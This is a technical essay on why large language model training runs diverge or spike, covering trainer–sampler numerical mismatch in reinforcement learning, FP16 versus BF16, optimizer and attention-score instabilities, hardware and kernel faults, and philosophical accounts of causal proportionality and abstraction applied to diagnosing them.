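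Exact agreement requires more than batch-invariant kernels. If the trainer splits a layer across four GPUs and the sampler uses two, they may add the partial results in different orders. One solution is to fix a tree of additions, such as (a + b) + (c + d), which gives the same bits whether one, two or four GPUs hold the four parts. The VeXact team argues that the method can be fast enough for large runs, citing work on such kernels and the batch-invariant kernels that DeepSeek optimized for its V4 model. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the SGLang engine adopted the Thinking Machines approach.

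Qi and colleagues object that aligning two programs takes expert knowledge and a lot of engineering, and that the result may not carry over to another framework or model. The two programs also can't match bit for bit when the sampler uses a lower-precision number format than the trainer, which some teams choose deliberately to generate answers faster.

### Correcting the mismatch statistically

Importance ratios work with any pair of programs, but a few extreme ratios can dominate the update. Yu and colleagues separate a token's ratio into two factors. The odds of a token are its probability divided by the probability of all other tokens. If p is the trainer's probability and D is the trainer's odds divided by the sampler's odds, then

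ratio = p + (1 − p) D

With D = 2, the ratio is 1.9 for a token with p = 0.1 but only 1.01 for one with p = 0.99. A fixed limit on the ratio therefore mostly affects improbable tokens, even when the programs disagree just as much about probable ones.

In a mixture-of-experts model after reinforcement learning, D averaged about 7, but D² averaged 9.2 million because D was enormous for a few tokens. The exact correction is unbiased, but it made the team's upper bound on the gradient's error more than 20 times as high as without any mismatch correction. The team's method, which limits D instead of the ratio, had the best average score on five mathematics benchmarks for each of three mixture-of-experts models.

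Rounding initially caused problems for this method too. For tokens that are almost certain, the limit on the ratio is so close to 1 that the difference is smaller than the spacing between stored log-probabilities. The correction therefore cut off rounding errors instead of real disagreements, and the average score fell from 34.8 to 29.0. Setting a minimum of 0.005 for 1 − p solved the problem.

Earlier results for statistical corrections were mixed. Qi and colleagues tested several corrections on 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model already solved between 20 and 80 per cent of the time. A sound algorithm should eventually train the model to solve nearly all of them. The ranges in the table cover results from two software frameworks.

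| Method | Format | Peak accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without correction | BF16 | 73–84% | Collapsed |
| GRPO, token ratios limited | BF16 | 82–88% | Collapsed |
| GRPO, one ratio per answer, extreme answers dropped | BF16 | 95% | Stable but slow |
| Basic update rule with importance ratio | FP16 | 99% | Stable |

The second row shows the correction of Yao and colleagues, which delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. The VeXact team found that the same correction came very close to the run without a mismatch if it also rejected whole answers on which the programs disagreed too much. The team could judge the rejection thresholds against VeXact, but a team without such a reference has to find them by trial and error.

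Qi and colleagues raise two more objections to corrections. The first is that corrections on top of GRPO need an extra forward pass, which they put at 25 per cent of training time, assuming that a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass. On that assumption, the extra pass increases training time by a third, and 25 per cent is its share of the new total. The second objection is that a correction improves the model as the trainer computes it, but users will get the model as the sampler computes it.

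Teams may need statistical corrections even if the programs agree exactly. To keep all their GPUs busy, many let the sampler continue with old weights while the trainer updates them, which makes the answers off-policy. But a correction for outdated answers may not handle numerical differences. The VeXact team cites experiments by Marek and Ryabinin (2026) in which methods that handled outdated answers failed on numerical differences. The correction of Yao and colleagues also stabilized training with a heavily quantized sampler, which stores numbers in very few bits. *FP8-RL* (2026), which describes a low-precision system for reinforcement learning, lists such corrections, exact agreement and FP16 as current ways to deal with the mismatch.

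### FP16 instead of BF16

Qi and colleagues propose the much simpler remedy of running both programs in FP16. This older 16-bit format has 5 exponent bits and 10 mantissa bits, compared with 8 and 7 in BF16. Its numbers are therefore eight times as closely spaced, so changing the order of addition changes the result less. In a comparison of complete answers, the mismatch was about 24 times smaller than with BF16.

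The benefit of FP16 appeared only in training. Before any reinforcement learning, the model scored 62.4 per cent on a set of competition problems in both BF16 and FP32, and 63.1 per cent in FP16. When training used FP16, the differences between algorithms almost vanished, and even the basic update rule in the last row of the table worked without a limit on its ratios. FP16 also made training more stable for a mixture-of-experts model, a 14-billion-weight model and a Llama-based model. The VeXact paper cites a 2026 study by Dirhoussi and colleagues that also found FP16 helpful.

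To separate the effects of the two programs, Qi and colleagues kept the trainer in BF16 and changed only the sampler's precision. With higher precision, training ran longer before collapsing. With FP32 it did not collapse, but sampling took nearly three times as long.

The mismatch requires both coarse rounding and a difference in how the two programs compute, so reducing either one helps. Calling BF16 the root cause goes too far, because programs that perform the same operations in the same order agree in any format, as VeXact shows. FP16 only reduces the rounding, so the programs can still choose different experts when two are nearly tied.

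FP16 also has a narrow range, from about 0.00006 (below which it loses precision) to 65,504. Trainers usually multiply the loss by a scale factor so that small gradients don't become zero, and reduce the factor when large ones overflow. Scaling may not be enough for every model. MiniMax-M1's gradients ranged from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁵, and most were below 10⁻¹⁴. Even if the factor raised the largest gradients to the top of FP16's range, those below about 10⁻¹⁴ would lose precision or become zero. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that the range could cause trouble in very large models, but expect engineers to solve this, as they did for FP8.

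## Which loss spikes a configuration can predict

Engineers have stabilized many training runs without examining any kernels. The usual sign of instability is a loss spike, a sudden rise in the training loss, after which the loss may recover or diverge. Some spikes come from low-level faults, such as defective GPUs. Others come from choices that the configuration shows, such as a learning rate that is too high or poorly chosen initial weights.

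Google's PaLM, a 2022 language model with 540 billion weights, had about 20 loss spikes during training. According to *COPUS* (2026), a study of how to choose batch sizes, the team recovered by returning to a checkpoint about 100 steps before each spike and skipping the data that had triggered it. To test whether the data were bad, the team also trained on the batches from around a spike starting from a different checkpoint, and no spike appeared.

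So the batches alone did not cause the spike, or they would have caused one from any starting point. The weights and the optimizer's state alone probably didn't cause it either, since skipping the batches was enough to avoid it. The batches and the model's state seem to have acted together. The test doesn't show what made the model vulnerable at that moment or what in the batches set off the spike. The two experiments also don't rule out a temporary hardware fault, which would also have gone away when the team restarted elsewhere or skipped data. Ruling that out would take another run with the same batches from the same checkpoint, in which the spike should return if hardware was not the cause.

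Such a spike did return in the training of a 375-billion-weight model, the largest in a family of open models described in *K2-Horizon* (2026, unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2). Near step 199,555 the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The team restarted ten times from the checkpoint at step 199,500. Six attempts reached step 199,538, and five of those spiked there or within four steps. An engineer then went back to step 196,000, and training passed the same point without a spike. If the batches were the same both times, only nondeterminism in the stack can have made the weights differ between the two passes, and no configuration could have predicted this particular spike. The run had trouble again around step 200,520, where it restarted from one checkpoint more than forty times before a deeper rollback got it through.

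The smaller models in the family show that the training data alone determine little about how often the loss spikes. The models with 7 and 32 billion weights saw the same batches at every step, yet the smaller one had 509 spikes and the larger one 105. The team counted a spike whenever the loss rose more than five typical fluctuations above its recent median, and included spikes on stretches of training that it later discarded.

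### Forecasting an instability from smaller models

Hardly anyone can afford to repeat a run of PaLM's size to study its failures. Wortsman, Liu and colleagues reproduced two known failures of large models in small ones by raising the learning rate (*Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, 2023). They trained models of many sizes at seven peak learning rates, from 0.0003 to 0.3, and compared the final losses. The remedies that worked in large models also worked in the small ones.

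In one of these failures, the attention scores (also called attention logits) grow too large. A score is the dot product of a query and a key, divided by the square root of d, the number of entries in each. If training doubles the length of both vectors, the score quadruples. As the scores and the gaps between them grow, softmax puts nearly all the attention on one token. Scores of 2 and 1 give weights of 0.73 and 0.27, but scores of 20 and 10 give 0.99995 and 0.00005.

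QK normalization prevents this by giving every query and key the length √d. No score can then exceed

(√d · √d) / √d = √d

which is 8 for a head with 64 entries, although most versions include a learned scale that can raise the limit. With QK normalization, a model with 1.2 billion weights trained successfully even at a learning rate of 0.3. Without it, the learning rate at which training diverged fell as the models got larger, so a setting that was safe for a small model could ruin a large one.

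The team used this pattern to predict a divergence. In each run without QK normalization, they recorded the largest attention score in the first layer after 2,000 steps. For each learning rate, they fitted a quadratic curve to this maximum as a function of model size. Every run with a maximum above 10,000 had diverged. At a learning rate of 0.01, none of the existing models had reached that value, but the team predicted from the curve that the next size, 4.8 billion weights, would. They trained that model and it diverged, with a maximum close to the predicted one.

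The forecast required a measurement from inside the smaller models and a threshold taken from runs that had already failed, but no knowledge of kernels, chips or rounding. The team checked the threshold separately by forcing attention scores of a chosen size on a model with 10 million weights. The loss began to worsen at scores of around 1,000, and by 10,000 it was worse than that of a model with no attention or feed-forward layers.

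This is a single successful forecast for a model one step up in size. It also concerns slow divergence, and Wortsman and colleagues state that they did not study sudden spikes.

### Steps that overshoot

Sudden spikes have a simple candidate explanation. Suppose the loss near its lowest point is ½hw², where w is the distance of a weight from its best value and h is the curvature, or steepness, of the valley. The gradient is hw, so a step with learning rate η changes w to

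w − ηhw = (1 − ηh)w

With a learning rate of η = 0.1 and a curvature of h = 10, one step moves the weight exactly to its best value. With h = 25, the step moves it from w to −1.5w, which is past the best value and further from it than before, and the next step moves it further still. Plain gradient descent becomes unstable in this way whenever ηh exceeds 2.

Research reviewed by Wortsman and colleagues suggests that training tends to increase the curvature until it crosses this limit. The loss then spikes, and the weights jump to a flatter region where training can continue. AdamW has a different limit, which depends on its running average of squared gradients. An ordinary setting controls how quickly old gradients fade from this average. Spikes tend to occur when they fade slowly, while faster fading lets the optimizer shrink its steps in time.

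*COPUS* describes loss spikes whose timing an engineer could predict, because they appear when the batch size increases mid-run. The learning rate rises with the batch size immediately, while AdamW's average still reflects the earlier gradients. According to the paper, this makes the steps too large until the average adjusts to the new ones. The spikes last only a few steps, and the loss recovers without intervention.

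It is unsettled whether overshooting causes the spikes in very large runs. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) shows a model with two weights whose loss rises tenfold within two steps before the model settles in a flatter region, but it lists the cause of spikes in large pre-training runs as an open problem.

### What the OLMo 2 team changed

The Allen Institute for AI had frequent loss spikes when training an earlier open model, OLMo-0424, and larger versions had more of them. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes how the team tested possible causes one at a time and found that most of the actual causes were settings.

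Changing how the weights were initialized had the largest effect. OLMo-0424 gave later layers smaller starting values, whereas OLMo 2 draws every weight from the same distribution, with a standard deviation of 0.02. To compare the two quickly, the team shortened the warm-up, the period in which the learning rate rises from zero, so that the loss spiked early with the old initialization. With the new one the loss did not spike, and the share of gradient norms at least seven standard deviations from the recent average fell from 0.40 to 0.03 per cent.

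An engineer can check an initialization before the first training step. The OLMo 2 team passed 50 documents through untrained models and measured the length of the activations at the first layer, |v|, and at the last, |v′|. The growth per layer is

λ = (1/number of layers) · log(|v′|/|v|)

A λ of 0.1 multiplies the length by e³·², or about 25, over 32 layers. The new initialization kept λ closer to zero for both activations and gradients at every model width tested.

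Another cause was ε, a small constant in AdamW. The optimizer divides each weight's update by the typical size of that weight's gradient, and adds ε to the divisor to prevent division by zero. For a gradient of 0.000003, the average size in OPEN-1B, the old setting of 10⁻⁵ would reduce the update to 23 per cent of its intended size. The new setting, 10⁻⁸, leaves it practically unchanged. After the change, the gradient norm settled sooner and stayed lower. Even 10⁻⁸ may be too large for some models. In the 4.8-billion-weight model of Wortsman and colleagues, trained at a learning rate of 0.3, gradients had shrunk to about 10⁻⁸, and lowering ε to 10⁻¹⁵ improved the loss.

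Weight decay on the token embeddings also caused instability, which the team attributed to large gradients. The decay made the embeddings very small, and the gradient through a normalization layer is inversely proportional to the length of its input.

The role of the data was harder to establish. Many batches at which spikes occurred contained long repetitions of the same few tokens. But a repeated sequence could cause a spike in a large model and not in a small one, or in one ordering of the data and not after reshuffling. The same sequence also appeared in batches that caused no spike. This fits PaLM's restart test. Masking the repetitions removed many, but not all, of the spikes in the gradient norm.

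The team also found a difference between two implementations of z-loss that did not appear in any setting. OLMo 2 uses z-loss, a penalty that keeps the output layer's scores from growing. One implementation came from the Flash Attention library and the other used plain PyTorch operations. Both gave the same value in the forward pass, but their backward passes differed and the z-loss curves drifted apart. The team suspected a difference in precision and saw no effect on the main loss or the model's abilities. As a precaution, it still went back to the point where the curves had separated and retrained from there.

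The resulting recipe has also produced stable training elsewhere. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports no significant spikes in the loss or gradient norm of OLMo-2-1B-Exp, a version of the 1-billion-weight model into which researchers had built several experiments.

### A harmless drift that rounding makes dangerous

PaLM's developers introduced z-loss in 2022 because the output scores had grown out of control, and it worked. Four years later, *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) offered an explanation of why this growth does harm.

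The output layer has a row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. In exact arithmetic, the gradients of these rows sum to zero, so plain gradient descent would leave the average row unchanged. But AdamW divides each gradient by its typical size. If three tokens have gradients of 2, −1 and −1, and each is of typical size for its token, AdamW turns them into 1, −1 and −1, which sum to −1. The average row therefore drifts, and all the output scores drift with it.

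The drift matters in BF16, even though shifting every score by the same amount leaves softmax unchanged in exact arithmetic. Suppose two tokens have scores of 1 and 1.5, and the drift lowers both by 1,000. Between 512 and 1,024, BF16 numbers are 4 apart, so −999 and −998.5 both round to −1,000. The second token should be 1.65 times as likely as the first, but after rounding they are equally likely. Z-loss counteracts the drift by penalizing the square of log Z, where Z is the sum of the exponentials of the scores, because shifting every score by c also shifts log Z by c.

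Chen and colleagues trained models with 28 million weights at a high learning rate for about 28 times the number of tokens usually considered optimal for their size. Training diverged earliest with the output layer entirely in BF16, later with mixed precision, and never with an FP32 output layer, although the output layer's scores grew in that case too. Replacing AdamW with plain gradient descent and momentum for the output layer alone stopped the growth and kept training stable in BF16.

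The configuration specifies the optimizer, the learning rate, the length of the run and the precision of the output layer, so an engineer who knows this mechanism can see the danger there. The experiments do not show how common the failure is in practice, because they provoked it in models of at most 1.4 billion weights by using learning rates far above those of large runs.

### Long runs with few spikes or none

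Moonshot trained Kimi K2, a mixture-of-experts model with a trillion weights, on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike, according to its report, *Kimi K2* (2025). The run used the Muon optimizer, which had made attention scores grow past 1,000 in a mid-sized trial. Capping the scores is a common remedy, but *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), a set of notes on the report, explains that the products of queries and keys still grow too large before the cap applies.

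Moonshot's method, QK-Clip, shrinks the weights themselves. After each step, if the largest score S in a head exceeds a threshold τ, it multiplies that head's query and key weights by √(τ/S). With a threshold of 100 and a largest score of 400, both sets of weights shrink by half and the score falls to 100. A Chinese commentary, *论文专题讲解:Kimi K2* (2025), reports that 12.7 per cent of heads exceeded the threshold at least once in the first 70,000 steps and none did afterwards.

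The mechanism behind QK-Clip is known, but the right threshold is less certain. Moonshot's threshold of 100 is well below the 1,000 at which the small test model of Wortsman and colleagues began to perform worse. Yet *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) found scores of about 4,800 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a finished, working model, and they hardly grew in further training. The cause of large scores also can't be determined from their size. In the model that failed after 25 billion tokens with FlashAttention-3, wrong gradients had driven the scores up, and clipping might have hidden the error without correcting it.

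DeepSeek had a harder time with its V4 models, the larger of which has 1.6 trillion weights. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that rolling back helped only for a while, because the spikes came back. They always went together with outliers in the mixture-of-experts layers, and the routing of tokens to experts seemed to make the outliers worse. The team found two remedies:

- Anticipatory routing chooses each token's experts with weights from some steps earlier, so that routing and the rest of the model no longer change in lockstep. It adds about 20 per cent to the running time, so the system switches it on only for a period after a spike.
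- Clamping limits the two factors that SwiGLU multiplies. One must stay between −10 and 10, and the other may not exceed 10, so no neuron can output more than about 100.

DeepSeek found both by trial and calls the theory behind them an open question. SwiGLU is known to produce outliers, which broke an FP8 run after 200 billion tokens, so there is some reason to expect clamping to help. This doesn't explain the role of routing.

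Other teams simply manage the spikes. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), on a 300-billion-weight model in the Ling series, calls them difficult to eliminate. The model's developers skip the update when a spike occurs and later mix the data back in at random, which makes sense if the harm depends on the model's state as well as the data.

In the *K2-Horizon* runs, the learning-rate schedule may have influenced when spikes occurred. The smallest model, whose learning rate declined over the run, had 91 per cent of its spikes in the first 40 per cent of training. The other models kept a constant rate and had between 43 and 67 per cent of their spikes in that period. The developers suspect that the constant rate led to the later spikes, though the smallest model also differed in other ways. The gradient norm gave hardly any warning. In the largest model, it was informative only in the last ten steps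 before a spike, when the spike may already have begun.

### Finding out which cause it was

A loss spike caused by an overshooting optimizer step can look the same on a chart as one caused by a broken chip. Engineers can tell the causes apart only by changing something and rerunning the steps.

| Suspected cause | Test | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| The batches alone | Train on them from several other checkpoints | A spike every time |
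| Batches and model state together | Exact replay, then the same batches from another checkpoint | A spike only in the exact replay |
| Model state alone | Skip the batches | A spike soon after, on other data |
| Rounding | Exact replay with one operation in higher precision | No spike |
| Defective GPU | Exact replay on different machines | A spike only when one particular machine takes part |
| Race condition | Many exact replays on several groups of machines | Spikes that come and go on all of them |

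A single replay is rarely enough to show whether a change prevented a spike. The spike at step 199,538 failed to appear in one of six attempts with nothing changed. If a higher precision had no effect, an engineer who tried it once would still have had about a one in six chance of seeing no spike. Three replays in a row without a spike would happen by luck about once in 216 times. Where the stack is deterministic, one exact replay shows whether the spike recurs. Changing the precision still gives an ambiguous result, because it slightly alters every later number and may avoid a spike that rounding did not cause. Chen and colleagues' comparison of three precisions is better evidence, because the failure came later with each increase in precision and the error in the output scores rose before each failure.

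Skipping data is the weakest test if engineers stop watching once the loss looks normal. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues skipped the batches that had triggered sudden spikes and restored the optimizer's earlier state, but this only delayed the spikes. Giving the normalization layers learned scales, an ordinary architectural setting, made such spikes much rarer in all five pairs of runs they compared.

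Nobody seems to have published what share of a large run's spikes have a known cause. *K2-Horizon* counts 1,316 spikes across its seven runs, including repeats on discarded stretches of training, but does not give a cause for each. Most spikes last a few steps, and rolling back is usually easier than investigating, so engineers have little reason to look for the cause.

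## The level of description at which each fault becomes predictable

The causes of failure that engineers found were at very different levels of the stack. The table compares ten cases. Its last column gives the least detailed description from which someone who knew how the fault works could have predicted the risk, though often not the step at which the fault would occur.

| Case | Where the cause lay | Trigger | Recurred exactly? | First visible sign and delay | What isolated it | Coarsest description that predicts it |
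|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defective GPUs at ByteDance | Circuits in one part of a chip | Certain numbers, formats and timings | No | Usually none; sometimes a spike or NaN | Same computation on a healthy machine | Condition of the individual chip |
| FP8 products on Hopper GPUs | 14-bit adder | Long sums | Yes | Error of nearly 2% in a test, at once | Setting the last bits of outputs to zero | Width of the adder, length of the sums |
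| Llama 2 in FP8 | SwiGLU outliers, outdated scale factors | Long training | Not reported | Divergence after 200 billion tokens | BF16 for SwiGLU's output alone | Activation function, scaling rule, length of run |
| GPT-2 with flash attention | Biased rounding of attention's output | Tied top scores, values of one sign | Diverged again on the same batches | Loss explosion near step 7,000 | Higher precision for one product | Kernel's rounding and formula for δ, frequency of ties |
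| 450-million-weight model with FA3 | Two rounding errors in the kernel | Very large keys and scores | Not tested | Gradient norm above 10 just before 30 billion tokens | FP32 backward pass on a frozen model | Kernel's rounding steps, size of the keys |
| PyTorch embedding race | Colliding threads | Few text tokens, in rare patterns | No | Alert after more than 3,000 steps | Bitwise comparison with a correct run | Kernel's source code, text tokens per call |
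| BLOOM | Clipping on one GPU only | Tensor parallelism | Yes | None in the loss; found by luck after 10 days | Later reproduction in a small model | Optimizer's rule for replicated weights |
| SmolLM3 | Same random seed on two GPUs | Tensor parallelism | Yes | Low scores at 1 trillion tokens | Runs with and without tensor parallelism | Rule for seeds |
| Reinforcement learning with vLLM | Sampler and trainer compute differently | Uncorrected updates | Collapsed with three seeds in a small model | Falling reward after step 280 | A sampler that matches the trainer exactly | How far the two programs disagree |
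| Growing attention scores | Learning rate too high for the model's size | Larger model | Every run with scores above 10,000 diverged | Large scores by step 2,000 | QK normalization | Configuration, scores from smaller models |

No single level of description would have predicted all ten faults. The configuration and some measurements from smaller models were enough to predict the runaway attention scores, but they would not have predicted the defective GPUs. A lower-level description doesn't always help either. An engineer who knew every circuit of the GPUs that trained BLOOM would still have missed the clipping bug, because it was a mistake in the optimizer's code.

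A description can also sound specific and still be too coarse to predict a fault. At ByteDance, Zhou and colleagues found 21 machines with silent data corruption, all of which had passed the vendor's health checks before training. The description "a GPU that passed its health check" therefore covers both good and faulty chips.

Engineers can fix a fault at a different level from the one that predicts it. Lei and colleagues traced wrong products to one execution unit, but the fix is to remove the whole GPU. Zhou and colleagues also list a run whose loss was wrong under activation offloading, a setting that temporarily moves intermediate results out of GPU memory. The cause was misuse of CUDA streams, the queues through which a GPU receives work. An engineer who knew nothing about streams could presumably have fixed the problem by turning the setting off.

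A successful fix can leave part of the fault in place. After Chen and colleagues repaired FA3's forward pass, training was stable, but the query gradients in one layer were still mostly error.

### When the finer details stop mattering

Philosophers and statisticians have worked out when a coarse description is good enough. None of the work below is about training runs, so applying it to them is an interpretation.

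Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, defines the central idea, conditional irrelevance, in terms of interventions. An intervention changes one variable from outside, so that any effect on the outcome comes from that change alone. Let X be a coarse variable, Y a finer detail and E the outcome. Y is irrelevant to E, conditional on X, if

- some interventions on X change E,
- some interventions on Y change E, and
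- with X held at a fixed value, no further change in Y that is compatible with this value changes E.

The standard example is a gas. The motion of its molecules affects the pressure, but given the temperature and volume, the paths of individual molecules make almost no further difference.

The FP8 adders are an example from training. An H100 and a B200 differ in the precision of a long sum mainly because their adders keep different numbers of digits. Once you know that number and the length of the sum, knowing which chip was used does little to improve a rough estimate of the error.

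The third condition covers every finer change, including those nobody has tried. Woodward points out that this is much stronger than saying several fine states can produce the same coarse one. A team that swaps one BF16 attention kernel for another and gets the same loss has not shown that the choice of kernel is irrelevant, because a third kernel, or the same two on a different run, could give a different result.

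Woodward accepts that complete irrelevance may be uncommon and allows weaker versions, in which the finer details matter in a few exceptional cases or are irrelevant only within a certain range. For a gas, the exceptions are so rare that their probability is practically zero. But a large training run repeats the same operations so often that an exception too rare to show up in tests, such as a race condition, can occur several times.

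### Causes that fit their effects

A description can be too coarse or too fine, and the philosopher Stephen Yablo's idea of proportionality covers both mistakes. *Proportionality* (2021) summarizes his example of a pigeon called Sophie that pecks at red targets of any shade and at nothing else. When she pecks at a scarlet target, Yablo prefers to say that its being red caused the peck, rather than its being scarlet, because she would also have pecked at a crimson one.

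Yablo makes this idea more exact in *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*, where one possible cause screens off another if the effect would still have occurred with the first and without the second. Red screens off scarlet in this way. When a cause is proportional, nothing more specific was needed for the effect, and nothing less specific would have been enough.

Three descriptions of the GPT-2 failure show the difference:

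- "Attention ran in BF16" is too coarse, because ordinary attention in BF16 trained normally.
- "Flash attention ran in BF16 on an A100" is too fine in one respect, because Qiu and Yao's findings also held on two other chips.
- "The backward pass computed δ from an output with a rounding bias" comes much closer to fitting the effect.

Naming the chip does no harm in the second description, but a reader might wrongly conclude that another chip would be safe. Yablo makes proportionality a condition for being a cause at all. Woodward disagrees and regards the claim about scarlet as true but incomplete, since it omits that other shades of red would have had the same effect. His view suits bug reports better, because "Training fails on an A100" can be true and still leave out what a user of another chip needs to know.

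Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, doubts that such criteria pick the right level. One of her counterexamples, which Woodward discusses, is a variable with only two values, scarlet and cyan. Sophie pecks at scarlet and not at cyan, so her behaviour depends perfectly on this odd variable. The GPT-2 users had a similar contrast if they compared flash attention in BF16 with ordinary attention in FP32. The first fails and the second works, but they differ in both attention implementation and precision, and the comparison doesn't show which difference matters.

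Woodward changed his definition in response. Among true causal claims about an outcome, he now prefers those that show more fully how the outcome depends on its causes. By this standard, testing all four combinations of kernel and format is better than testing two.

Another counterexample involves a cause described too broadly. Suppose tickling Sophie or stimulating her brain also makes her peck. Then "a red target, tickling or stimulation" covers every case but gives very little information about any of them. "A numerical fault somewhere in the stack" would be an equally uninformative explanation of a loss spike. Woodward replies that causes should be kept separate if someone can interfere with one without affecting the others. For example, blindfolding the pigeon stops her from responding to the target but not to tickling. Similarly, replacing a GPU removes a hardware defect but not a race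 condition.

### A setting without a single effect

Doctors who tell patients to lower their cholesterol assume that the method doesn't matter. Spirtes and Scheines show how this assumption can fail in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*. In their simplified example, total cholesterol consists of HDL, which prevents heart disease, and LDL, which causes it, and each can be low or high.

| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Probability of heart disease |
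|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 |

Setting total cholesterol to medium can therefore make heart disease very unlikely or very likely. Spirtes and Scheines call such a manipulation ambiguous. A clinical trial of one drug would produce a single figure, and its data would not show that another drug with the same effect on total cholesterol might have the opposite effect on heart disease. It would be more honest to report the whole range from 0.1 to 0.8, an average weighted by how likely each make-up is, or "can't tell".

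The setting "attention in BF16" is ambiguous in the same sense. It covers many kernels, and they had different effects in the two models researchers examined most closely.

| Attention in BF16 | GPT-2 | 450-million-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard flash attention | Diverged | Gradient norm blew up, loss 1.866 |
| Ordinary attention in the critical layer | Stable | Not trained |
| Flash attention with Qiu and Yao's softmax | Stable | Stalled |
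| FA3 with repaired forward pass | Not trained | Stable, loss 1.679 |
| FA3 with GProj | Not trained | Stable, loss 1.665 |

Predicting whether attention in BF16 is safe requires knowing both the kernel's arithmetic and the range of numbers it will process. Knowing the kernel alone isn't always enough, because the modified softmax that worked for GPT-2 failed in the other model, which had much larger attention scores.

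*Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation* turns this problem into a rule for choosing a level. It groups two fine states x₁ and x₂ together exactly when bringing about either one gives the outcome Y the same probabilities:

P(Y | do(x₁)) = P(Y | do(x₂))

Here "do" marks an intervention rather than an observation. The resulting groups form the coarsest variable for which each value has a single, determinate effect. According to the paper, this variable is also the proportional cause. For GPT-2, if the outcome is only whether training stays stable, the rule would put ordinary attention and the modified softmax in one group and standard flash attention in another.

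### Intervening first or coarsening first

The theory of causal abstraction extends this test from a single variable to a whole model. The survey *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability* (2024) credits the groundwork for the theory to a 2017 paper by Rubenstein and colleagues, and its formal introduction to Beckers, Halpern and colleagues, whose first paper on it is *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018).

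The theory starts with a detailed model and a coarse one, and with two translations between them. One, τ, turns a detailed result into a coarse result. The other, ω, turns a detailed intervention i into its coarse counterpart. The coarse model is a valid abstraction if, for every intervention under consideration,

τ(detailed result after i) = coarse result after ω(i)

Engineers must get the same answer whether they make the detailed change and then simplify the result, or simplify the change and then use the coarse model. If chance plays a part, both answers are probability distributions.

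Let the detailed interventions be "use flash attention" and "use ordinary attention" in the critical layer of GPT-2, both in BF16. Let τ keep only whether the run trains or diverges. The left side is then "diverges" for flash attention and "trains" for ordinary attention. On the right side, both interventions become "use attention in BF16", so no coarse model with this setting can pass, because it gives the same result for both. A coarse model that distinguishes flash attention from ordinary attention passes for these two kernels.

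*Towards Computing an Optimal Abstraction for Structural Causal Models* (2022) uses a definition that breaks the simplification of a causal model into three choices: which detailed variables to keep, which coarse variable each one belongs to, and how their values correspond. An engineer who describes a run by its configuration makes all three choices without writing them down. She leaves out the chips' serial numbers, groups the choice of kernel under the number format setting, and maps several kernels to the same value, BF16.

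The definitions also differ in which interventions they cover. According to *Continual Causal Abstractions* (2022), Rubenstein and colleagues consider only a selected set, whereas Beckers and Halpern consider all possible interventions. No ordinary configuration would pass a test that covered every possible change to the stack, because swapping a good chip for a defective one is such a change. A team can therefore only ask whether its description is adequate for the changes it expects.

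### The outcome and the range of changes

The right level of description depends on the outcome someone wants to predict. In a second version of the cholesterol example, Spirtes and Scheines let heart disease depend only on total cholesterol. Setting the total to medium then has a determinate effect on heart disease, whose probability is 0.3 regardless of the HDL level. The effect on another disease, which depends on HDL alone, is still ambiguous because its probability can be 0.2 or 0.9.

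Predicting a training run's final loss does not usually require knowing the order of additions, but an auditor needs that order to recompute a step of OPEN-1B bit for bit. A description that predicts the loss well may therefore be useless to the auditor.

BLOOM's clipping bug did not matter for the loss during training, but it would have for the loss of the merged model. SmolLM3's short experiments could be used to rank versions of the model, but not to show that all of them were worse than they should have been.

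The right level of description depends just as much on the range of changes it must cover. A team that trains only on B200s may need to know only that its matrix products use FP8, because these chips add up the products precisely. If the team also uses H100s, it needs to know the width of the adder. A text-only model with large micro-batches never runs the PyTorch embedding kernel that has a race condition, so its developers can ignore the race until they add images. The range also includes the length of training. In the FP8 run of Llama 2, "FP8 trains as well as BF16" was a good summary for the first 100 billion tokens but was no longer true at 200 billion.

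In each of these examples, an unchanged description becomes inadequate when someone uses it where the missing detail matters. The description itself doesn't show where that point is.

### Does a finer description always explain more?

One view is that a finer description of a training run always explains more. Every coarse fact about a run depends on finer ones, down to individual bits, so it seems that a complete record of the bits could be used to answer every question that a configuration can, and more. Franklin-Hall argues that the interventionist standard of explanation, which Woodward defends, leads to this view. By that standard, an explanation is better if it shows more about what would have happened under other conditions, and a finer theory covers more conditions. High-level explanations would then be "uniformly impoverished". She counts this against the standard, because many of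 the best explanations of ordinary events are high-level, such as those that cite a criminal's anger or a rise in interest rates.

Woodward first replies that an explanation has to show how the outcome depends on its causes. Having a finer theory from which someone could in principle derive that dependence isn't enough. In the 1950s, the physicist Richard Feynman said that he did not understand superconductivity, although he had helped create the theory that governs the electrons involved. Woodward also replies that a coarse explanation loses nothing by omitting details that are conditionally irrelevant, meaning that the outcome doesn't depend on them once the coarse facts are given.

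*Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation* takes the opposite view, arguing that a coarse causal claim is more informative whenever its effect is determinate. "Red makes Sophie peck" implies that scarlet does, while the claim about scarlet implies nothing about crimson. This is convincing against a claim about a single shade, but a complete list of shades, with Sophie's response to each, contains the same information as the claim about red. Woodward makes this point about a similar example, and therefore claims only that a coarse explanation can be no worse than a fine one.

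For engineers, the argument for coarse claims is stronger than this tie suggests, because they never have the complete list. Qiu and Yao's explanation covers kernels that nobody has written yet, which a list of tested kernels cannot do. But the argument works only if the effect is determinate, which an engineer about to replace a kernel usually doesn't know.

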